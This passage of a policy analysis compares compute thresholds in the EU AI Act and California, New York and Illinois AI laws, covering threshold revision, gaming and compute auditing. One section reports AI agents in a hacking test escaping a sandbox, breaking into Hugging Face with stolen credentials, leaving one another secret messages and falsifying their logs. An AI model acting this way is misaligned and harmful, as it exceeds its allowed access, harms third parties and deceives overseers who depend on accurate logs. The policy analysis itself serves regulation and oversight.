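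By early 2026, the Commission had an internal list of priorities for the year that included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models were at the top of the list. Bertuzzi (2026), in the original report on the list, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, wrote that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis cautions that this may not rule out adopting the criteria in 2026.

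The order in which the Commission reviews the threshold and the designation criteria matters. A higher threshold releases some models, and designation is how the Commission keeps the dangerous ones in scope. If the Commission reviews the threshold first and leaves the criteria for later, it will find an increase harder to justify.

A review is also a weaker commitment than an update. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't promised a new number, despite pressure from experts and EU governments. The July amendments left Article 51 unchanged, so the old threshold was still in place when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. No draft or adopted delegated act on the threshold was publicly known by early December 2026.

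### Whether to keep the number

Legal certainty is a good reason to give notice before lowering the 10^25 threshold, but a weak reason not to raise it. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a training run, a company could find itself with duties it hadn't budgeted for. Raising the threshold removes duties, and a company that had already prepared for them would lose little except some money.

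*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports keeping compute for now as an imperfect measure. It argues that relying entirely on benchmarks would create legal uncertainty, because models quickly reach the top scores and testers keep replacing the tests. It proposes a capability test as an option alongside compute. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, objects to the use of a single quantity, which it considers a significant departure from the Act's original approach of not tying rules to a particular technology. Replacing 10^25 with another number would not address that objection.

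The more serious reason for caution is that a higher threshold might leave out models that pose real risks. If the EU adopted 10^26, for example, the presumption would no longer apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, judging by McCandlish's statement, and their compute would no longer require Anthropic to notify the Commission of them. Legally, any model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class, however little compute it took. But according to the guidelines, until a delegated act adds other tests, only compute triggers notification, either the model's own total or the amount someone used to modify a covered model.

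The argument for changing the threshold is workload. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That was about one person for each model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP reaches the 103 to 306 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028, each person would have between three and nine. Not all of those models will be on the EU market, and some will share a provider, so the actual workload should be lighter.

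Staff shortages would be a poor reason to exempt a dangerous model from the rules. The Commission could hire more people, or it could keep the threshold and concentrate its checks on the strongest models. Concentrating its checks would reduce the Commission's workload, but providers of weaker models above the threshold would still have to carry out the full set of evaluations and risk assessments.

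Splitting the duties between two thresholds would address both concerns, but Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to do it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, but not divide the duties that apply above it.

The Commission could use its existing powers to combine a moderate increase in the threshold with a benchmark test in the same delegated act. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would exclude the weakest models now in scope, while the benchmark would cover efficient models below the threshold. The benchmark would add some uncertainty, which the Commission could reduce by naming the tests in advance and giving providers a few months to comply after their models reach the required score. The delegated act should also specify what happens to models already classified as having systemic risk when the threshold rises, because Article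 51 doesn't.

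## California's annual review and the limits it may lead to

Each year a California state department must advise the legislature on whether the definitions in SB 53 are still suitable. The legislature can ignore the advice, and no state official can change the compute threshold. Two earlier texts would have let the executive branch set a new threshold itself. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold but has no schedule for reviewing it.

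### The agency in SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations every year updating the compute figure and a second one for models that developers make by fine-tuning an existing model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and several kinds of safety expert, would have had to approve each regulation.

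The California Legislature's text required the agency to consider how much compute developers had used for models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. The agency also had to consider federal thresholds and the views of outside groups. The first factor would have tied the compute threshold to evidence about danger, which SB 53's criteria don't do.

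If the agency issued no regulation by 1 January 2027, the bill's original figures, including the 10^26 threshold, would have stayed in force until it did. This default would have prevented a gap in the law, but it put no pressure on the agency to act.

The $100 million test would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. Inside Global Tech pointed out that the agency could adjust the compute figure but not the dollar figure. This limited the agency's options, because a model had to exceed both. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 price, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that price, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have added no models, because the cost test would still have excluded everything below about 1.4 × 10^26. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising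 the compute threshold but could hardly have widened it, and falling chip prices would have narrowed it further every year.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". But the bill had a stronger mechanism for doing so than the law he signed a year later.

### The Attorney General in the draft of SB 53

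The July 2025 draft of SB 53 initially defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation each year, and the original definition would apply until the first regulation appeared.

The draft let the Attorney General keep the definition focused on rich companies at the frontier, but not extend it to other developers. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the next step was to send the legislature a report with a proposal. Covering those developers would have required a new law, so the Attorney General could have narrowed a definition that was too broad more quickly than the legislature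 could have expanded one that was too narrow.

The draft was also broader than the final law. Once a company had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, its duties covered its other general-purpose models, including smaller ones, unless its safety protocol excluded them as posing no material catastrophic risk. If a company like Anthropic had one model above the threshold, it could not have avoided incident reporting for another model merely by training it efficiently.

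By September 2025, the bill's author had removed all of this to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amendments replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report. They also limited the law to models above the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold, which the committee had added in July, from $100 million to $500 million.

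| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definition | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature |
| Yearly step | Agency must issue regulations | Attorney General may issue regulations | Department of Technology must make recommendations |
| If nobody acts | 10^26 FLOP stays | 10^26 FLOP stays | 10^26 FLOP stays |
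| Limit on the power | Agency can't change the cost test, except that it rises with inflation | Attorney General can't add poorer developers or those far behind the frontier | None, apart from the usual limits on legislation |

### What the yearly report must weigh

The Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027. It must say whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces, lists five things to take into account:

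- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, with a duty to match a federal definition where that suits the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how far developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply to them, with earlier answers preferred
- how complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a person or a model, with simpler tests preferred
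- how far outsiders can verify the answer

The last three criteria favour compute over most alternatives because it is a single number that developers know in advance and outsiders can partly check. The Department could therefore conclude that compute has become a poor guide to ability and still find that the criteria support keeping it.

The clause does not define "the frontier", and whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the term means. If it means the models with the largest training runs, growth in those runs is a reason to raise the threshold. If it means the most capable models, the threshold has to fall, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since a definition that leaves out some of the most capable models hardly tracks the frontier.

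The first report also starts from old evidence. The California Department of Technology committed to reviewing only public comments received before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell before OpenAI's models attacked another company in July, and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The Department can still consider both events because the law requires it to assess recent developments, but nobody could comment on them through the official form. The State of California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists annual due dates up to 2039 and showed no filed report as of August 2026.

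A recommendation made on time could still take a year to become law. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. If a bill based on the first report followed the same schedule, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the comment period closed. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 5.7 over those 19 months.

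### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, by the company's account, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The company said it had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

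The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

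*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a Mission Local article (Pho, 2026), also reports findings from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

SB 53 was then in its first year. OpenAI published the details itself, and state officials said the company had no duty to report them.

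### Which rule excluded the incident

Accounts differ on why the law didn't apply. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED attributed the exclusion to the law's narrow definition of an incident and to an exception for safety evaluations. In December the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it was "unclear" whether the attack had been reportable. Part of the confusion comes from the word "threshold", which can mean the amount of compute or the amount of harm.

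The September 2025 committee analysis lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack can be compared with each.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
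| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The fourth kind has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so if "this behavior" means deceiving OpenAI, the exception doesn't clearly apply, and the false logs and secret messages could count. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore goes further than the text. To count, though, the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A strict regulator could say that agents show such a risk when they escape and attack a stranger's servers. The Office of Emergency Services took the narrower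 view, and a spokesperson said the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The duty to report also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model took part in the attack. If both took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the law would have excluded the attack however it defined an incident. None of the officials quoted gave the models' training compute or cited it as a reason.

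The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported explanation. The compute threshold may be a second one, but public evidence can neither confirm nor rule it out. California has to change both to close the gap, because if it only widened the definition, it would still have no right to a report if one of Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP did the same thing.

The earlier texts would probably have covered the attack better. The July 2025 draft counted a loss of control that damaged property rights, but the September amendments narrowed this to death or injury. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as well as critical failures of technical controls, if either raised the risk of a critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the definition,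 but SB 1047 also applied only above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, so his claim depends on the same unpublished figures.

### From the executive order to the November report

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 the company wanted California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own in which AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

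On 18 September Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and named four to consider:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the largest developers' offices to carry out audits and evaluations
- having such organizations check the safety frameworks and risk reports that companies file
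- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones

The fourth item addresses the definition that had let the attack go unreported. The compute threshold isn't among the four items, although the order allowed the agency to go beyond them.

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing continue through training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown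 in an emergency.

The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A compute threshold determines which companies have duties, but this cap would restrict how fast those companies may develop AI.

The summary calls for baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would need no compute threshold. The state would still have to decide which companies need continuous testing, since it could not test every firm that trains a model. None of the summary's three main recommendations includes a new number for making that decision.

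Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Lawmakers introduced several AI bills before then, on 7 December, the first day of the new session, although the session does not start in earnest until 4 January, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The legislature had a proposal for a new threshold before the Department of Technology's first report on the subject was due. A public scandal and an executive order had led to that proposal in under five months.

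### AB 1 and the lower threshold

According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the December bills, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. It would also define a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of one with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trains large models with investors' money would then have the full set of duties, which it can avoid under the present law.

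The bill would also define an incident to include the losses of control that came to light in the summer, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. AB 1 would therefore remove both possible reasons why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack, unless the models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

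Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a little over twice as many models at the end of 2028 as a threshold of 10^26. Many of the added models will come from companies that already have duties, and the spending test would exempt small firms from the heaviest requirements.

Better algorithms have already reduced the compute needed for a given ability by more than the proposed tenfold cut, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The 10^26 figure dates from the federal executive order of October 2023. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at that time takes about 3 × 10^24 now. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability, 10^25 is still about three times too high. It would also match the EU's figure, which would make compliance easier for developers that operate in both places, although the EU is under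 pressure to raise its number just as California considers adopting it.

### How SB 27 would limit AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, takes up the report's idea of a cap. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Its main limits apply to "very large frontier developers", companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) counts five targeted companies.

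The first limit is a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research and development, which includes training models and running experiments and AI agents that do research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, 30 for serving customers and 10 for safety. To meet a cap of 40 percent, it could move 20 units from research to other uses, or it could keep all 60 research units and add 50 units for customers, since 60 is 40 percent of 150.

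Unlike a threshold in FLOP, a cap expressed as a share doesn't go out of date when everyone buys more chips. But it lets research grow as fast as the rest of the business, and it is easier to meet for a company whose customers use a lot of compute. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, has mixed feelings about the bill because of such fractional caps but supports other parts of it.

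The second limit is a waiting period, which Lifland and colleagues call a deployment lag. For a set time after the last change to a frontier model's parameters, the developer could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how the developer designs or trains frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

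With a 90-day wait, a model that finished training on 1 May could start helping with research on 30 July. If the developer fine-tuned it on 15 July, the wait would restart and end on 13 October. The rule would discourage companies from frequently updating models they want to use for their own research. It is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each new model immediately helps to build the next.

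The bill would also require companies to publish "frontier visibility reports". These would cover the abilities of a company's frontier models and how it allocates its compute, and would include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would be monthly and would show how much compute goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers.

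From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI development by other means, or make companies reserve some of their compute for safety work. Mowshowitz thinks this could extend to absolute limits on how capable models may become. According to Focal News, the office would adjust the caps every quarter. With monthly data and quarterly decisions, California could revise a limit within a few months. No compute threshold set by law has been revised that quickly so far. With that much discretion, the office could also loosen the limits, and companies would have little certainty about next year's research budget.

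Several of the most important numbers are still blank.

| Part of the bill | Starts | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | 1 April 2027 | The maximum percentage |
| Waiting period | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
| State power to set other limits | July 2027 | Which limits the office would choose |
| Independent verification of reports | 1 October 2028 | |
| Fines, per violation per day | | The percentage of global revenue that applies when it exceeds $1 million |

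Nobody can say how much the bill would slow the leading companies until legislators fill in the first two. A cap of 90 percent and a wait of one week, for example, would change little.

### Objections to SB 27

The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the bill, Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They hope it might, "quite optimistically", delay dangerous developments by about a year.

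Their main objection is that models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, so a company could do its research with small, efficient models instead. They think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. The cap might have the same weakness. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

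How serious this is depends on how fast training efficiency improves. If it improves threefold a year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 1.7. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would then match a six-month-old model trained with 1.7 × 10^25, but not one trained with 5 × 10^25. The exemption would defeat the waiting period immediately only if efficiency improved much faster than that or the older models were fairly small. But even at threefold a year, after two years an exempt model would match one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the law began. SB 27 would therefore need regular revision of its threshold, which SB 53 lacks.

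The $1 billion test counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might escape the cap by shifting its spending to smaller models. Companies could also leave research to outsiders. Start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and their results might reach the developer.

Lifland and colleagues also object that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer could choose the method, and assign its chips to tasks, to make its reported research share as small as possible. Suppose half of a company's chips do research at 40 percent of their peak speed and the other half serve customers at 10 percent. Research takes 80 percent of the operations the chips perform, but only 50 percent of their peak capacity. If the bill accepted both methods, the company could meet a cap of 60 percent by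 reporting peak capacity, without changing how it uses its chips. The state could fix most of this by requiring a single method before the cap starts.

The companies' figures would not need an independent check until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no auditing power of its own and would have to rely on the companies' reports. Lifland and colleagues also think the definition of the waiting period is somewhat vague for a rule that courts may have to enforce, and they worry that fines without criminal penalties might be too weak.

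They still worry that the bill would come too late. A start on 1 April 2027 would be less than four months after the bill's introduction, which is very fast for a legislature. Yet the earliest of their median forecasts for an AI system that surpasses human AI researchers is May 2027, and the others fall later that year. These forecasts are uncertain, but a late start would matter even if they are wrong by a year or two, because a waiting period is most useful while AI is taking over research.

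The replies so far are mostly about urgency. Mowshowitz expects "very good objections" to the main provisions. A year ago he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks that risk is worth taking. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, arguing that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. This argument is a fair answer to complaints about the size of the fines, but a weaker one to complaints about the exemption and the choice of measurement method, since legislators could easily correct both now.

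The exemption is useful because the waiting period would otherwise apply to every minor model that a large company updates, including small tools that pose no risk of speeding up research. A benchmark test alongside the compute threshold could exempt those tools without exempting efficient models that are good at AI research.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also put 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in their statutes, so a change in California would not change their thresholds. New York's legislature has already revised its definition once, in March 2026, to align it with California's, more than nine months before the law was due to apply.

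AB 1 would undo that alignment. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be a frontier model in California but not in the other two states. If a company had trained nothing larger and spent enough on research, it would have to accept state-assigned evaluators in California, but Illinois would not require an audit. The other states could follow California, as they did with SB 53, but each would have to make the change separately.

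Congress could also stop the states from acting. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it as written, it could block parts of AB 1 and SB 27 before California filled in the blank numbers.

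## Gaming, verification and enforcement

The EU and the American states rely on developers to work out whether they have crossed a threshold. Crossing it means paying for reports, evaluations and perhaps an audit, so developers near the threshold have a reason to be careful about how they calculate their figure.

Developers have the strongest incentive to stay below a compute threshold when their planned training run is just above it. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5 percent, avoid the American laws and still get almost the same model, while one planning 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its run by two thirds. Spreading duties over two or more thresholds weakens the incentive, because fewer duties take effect at each one.

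Developers can game a threshold in three main ways, and each calls for different rules.

| Type of gaming | Example | Rules that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourable accounting method | Leaving the teacher model out of the total | One method for every developer, covering all stages of training, with an itemised report |
| Changing the product or the company | Stopping a run just below the line, or moving sales to an affiliate | Grouping of affiliates, look-back periods, a second indicator |
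| Influencing a published figure | Testing a weakened version of a model | Independent tests, and a formula that no single figure can move far |

### Choosing an accounting method

A model's compute total depends on which uses of compute the rule counts. For example, a developer might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It might also use 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, 6 × 10^25 to train a teacher model, 0.5 × 10^25 on reward models and 1 × 10^25 on stretches of training it later discards.

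| What the rule counts | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 5 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 7 | No |
| The same, plus private synthetic data | 8 | No |
| Everything the project used | 15.5 | Yes |

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting all the compute and money a project uses. It criticises an industry forum's advice to count only end-to-end training and to exclude discarded branches and repeated computations. It also recommends itemised reports, which would help a regulator see what a developer had left out, but allows reasonable estimates.

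It allows two exclusions. Developers could leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, so that a law doesn't discourage safety research. They could also leave out the compute behind open resources, but only if those resources existed before the project. That condition would close the gap in the EU guidelines that lets a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

Teacher models are harder to count because one teacher can train many students. Suppose a teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the law adds all of that to each student's total, even a tiny model for a phone will exceed 10^26. If the law divides it among the students, a developer with ten students adds only 1.2 × 10^25 to each, and can lower that figure by training more students. Counting the teacher's compute in full is safer, provided that developers can get an exemption for students that perform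 poorly in tests.

EU law is unclear on whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts towards the total for a model distilled from it. The Commission's list of exceptions does not include the training of a teacher model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when a developer distils it or stores its parameters less precisely. That interpretation concerns the lower threshold for general-purpose models. Two developers could still reach different totals in good faith, and a developer acting in bad faith could pick the lower total.

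### Changing the product or the company

A company can change what it does without reducing the risk much. For example, a group of companies might train related models in separate subsidiaries or book its AI sales through one of them. The state laws address the second tactic by including affiliates' revenue. A compute rule needs similar wording, so that two affiliates that each do half of a model's training have to combine their compute totals.

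A company can also divide the work by fine-tuning in stages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the EU's one-third rule for modified models. Under that rule, three rounds of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would each stay below the limit, although together they would equal three quarters of the original run. The rule should therefore add up all the rounds that one corporate group carries out on the same original.

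A company can also move revenue from one year to the next. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer on course for $510 million could delay $15 million of sales from December to January and finish at $495 million. A test based on any 12 consecutive months would catch most such shifts, because the 12 months ending in January would include both the delayed sales and most of the original year's revenue.

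No accounting rule can stop a developer from training a smaller model. A second indicator alongside training compute helps because a change that lowers one often leaves the other unchanged or raises it. Distillation, for instance, reduces training compute, but a well-distilled model still scores highly on benchmarks. The rule must therefore cover any model that reaches either threshold, even if it doesn't reach both.

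Keeping a model inside the company may also change which duties apply. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the European Commission guidelines, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. In a law concerned with what models do inside a company, duties should start with training or internal use, as they would for risk assessments under AB 1.

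### Influencing a published figure

If a threshold depended on benchmark scores, a developer could submit a version of its model with fewer tools or less time per question than customers get. The rule should require independent testers to use the strongest configuration available to anyone, inside or outside the company, and should count the highest score. Testers would also need to repeat the tests after major updates. A compute threshold alongside the benchmark would still cover a large model that scored suspiciously low.

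A company can raise a frontier-relative threshold by overstating the compute it used. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest run, and the company with the largest run reports 8 × 10^26 FLOP when it used 4 × 10^26. The threshold doubles from 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, which exempts the company's own model at 6 × 10^25 and any rival models trained with similar compute. Basing the formula on the third-largest run, and accepting only figures checked by an auditor, would prevent one company from raising the threshold this way alone.

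### What companies did under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best measured evidence of this kind of avoidance comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to them. The duty resembles the Illinois audit, which also examines a company's controls.

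The US Securities and Exchange Commission postponed section 404 for companies with a public float below $75 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) defines public float as the market value of a company's shares not held by its affiliates. A company could therefore reduce its float without shrinking its business, for example by moving shares to insiders. The revenue tests in the AI laws avoid this weakness because they count affiliates.

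*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) covers the years 2003 to 2008, when the SEC kept extending the postponement. Compared with control firms, companies that had a reason to stay below $75 million invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to lower a share price. So companies changed their business and also influenced the published figure that the rule depended on.

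One of these responses is to borrow instead of issuing shares, which keeps a company's float down. But according to the 2016 article, such choices probably have drawbacks, since small firms already tend to have more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy.

A second research method looks for "bunching", an unusually large number of companies just below a threshold. If the numbers of companies at other sizes suggest that about 100 should have a float between $70 million and $75 million, but 130 do, the extra 30 have probably held their float down. The size of the excess also shows roughly how much companies will give up to avoid the rule. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (2016) applied this method to section 404(b), using about 161,000 yearly observations of companies from 1993 to 2015. It took the float figures from annual reports because standard databases didn't contain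 them.

The $75 million line also came to serve several purposes. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), from 2002 companies below it got more time to file their reports, and from 2008 they got simpler disclosure rules. Each advantage gave companies another reason to stay below the line. The American AI laws similarly use the $500 million revenue line to trigger the safety framework, the main penalties and, in Illinois, the audit.

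Bunching would be very hard to detect among AI developers. The Sarbanes-Oxley data cover about 7,000 companies a year, whereas about a dozen companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to show whether a training run stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP or continued to 1.1 × 10^26.

Training a model below a compute threshold doesn't prove that a developer is avoiding regulation either. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the American threshold, but efficient training saves money regardless of the law. Proof would require something like a planning document showing that a developer shortened a training run because of the law. For now, the case for anti-gaming rules in AI law rests on incentives and on how companies have behaved under other laws.

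### Checking a compute report

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that auditors must confirm both that the compute they can see went where the company said and that the company has no other compute hidden from them. The second check is needed because even perfect logs from one data centre are little help if the company trained its model in another.

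Four kinds of record are useful, and each makes up for gaps in the others.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workload logs | Which jobs ran, for how long and on which chips | Jobs that the company never logged or described wrongly |
| Chip inventory | The most compute a company could have used | What the chips were doing |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chip-hours a customer rented | The purpose of the work, and chips from other suppliers |
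| On-site audit | Whether logs and inventory match the machines | Sites that the auditor doesn't know about |

Suppose a company reports a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has 20,000 H100 chips, which it could have used for 100 days. At full speed the chips could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and at a realistic 40 percent utilisation about 6.8 × 10^25. The reported figure is possible, but it accounts for less than half of what the chips would normally have done, so the auditor can ask for logs of the remaining work. If the company had reported 3 × 10^26, the auditor could have told from the inventory alone that the figure was wrong or that the company had used other chips.

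Cloud records are valuable because they come from another company, whose own invoices support them. They are of little use for a developer that owns its data centres. A developer that rents from several suppliers can appear to each of them to use little compute, so the regulator needs the right to request records from every supplier and add them together.

Inventories based on sales records have gaps too. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A large American or European developer would find it harder to hide a data centre, which needs staff, a building and a lot of electricity, but the regulator can't rely on sales records to locate every chip.

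In an on-site audit, an auditor could pick a job from the log, find the machines that ran it, and compare its start and end times with the data centre's own records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits based on secure access to information that companies don't publish. Physical measurements may eventually help too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches its declared work.

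These checks all depend on records that a company might delete within months. A law should therefore require developers to keep training logs for several years, including for models below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could report a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and discard the only evidence for or against it.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for such records. The plan is meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. This limit requires verified figures, so the plan sets out how companies should produce them and how auditors should check them.

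A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. Each research entry would list the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and link to any other jobs that the logged job started. The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the work into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. "Capabilities" work would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety.

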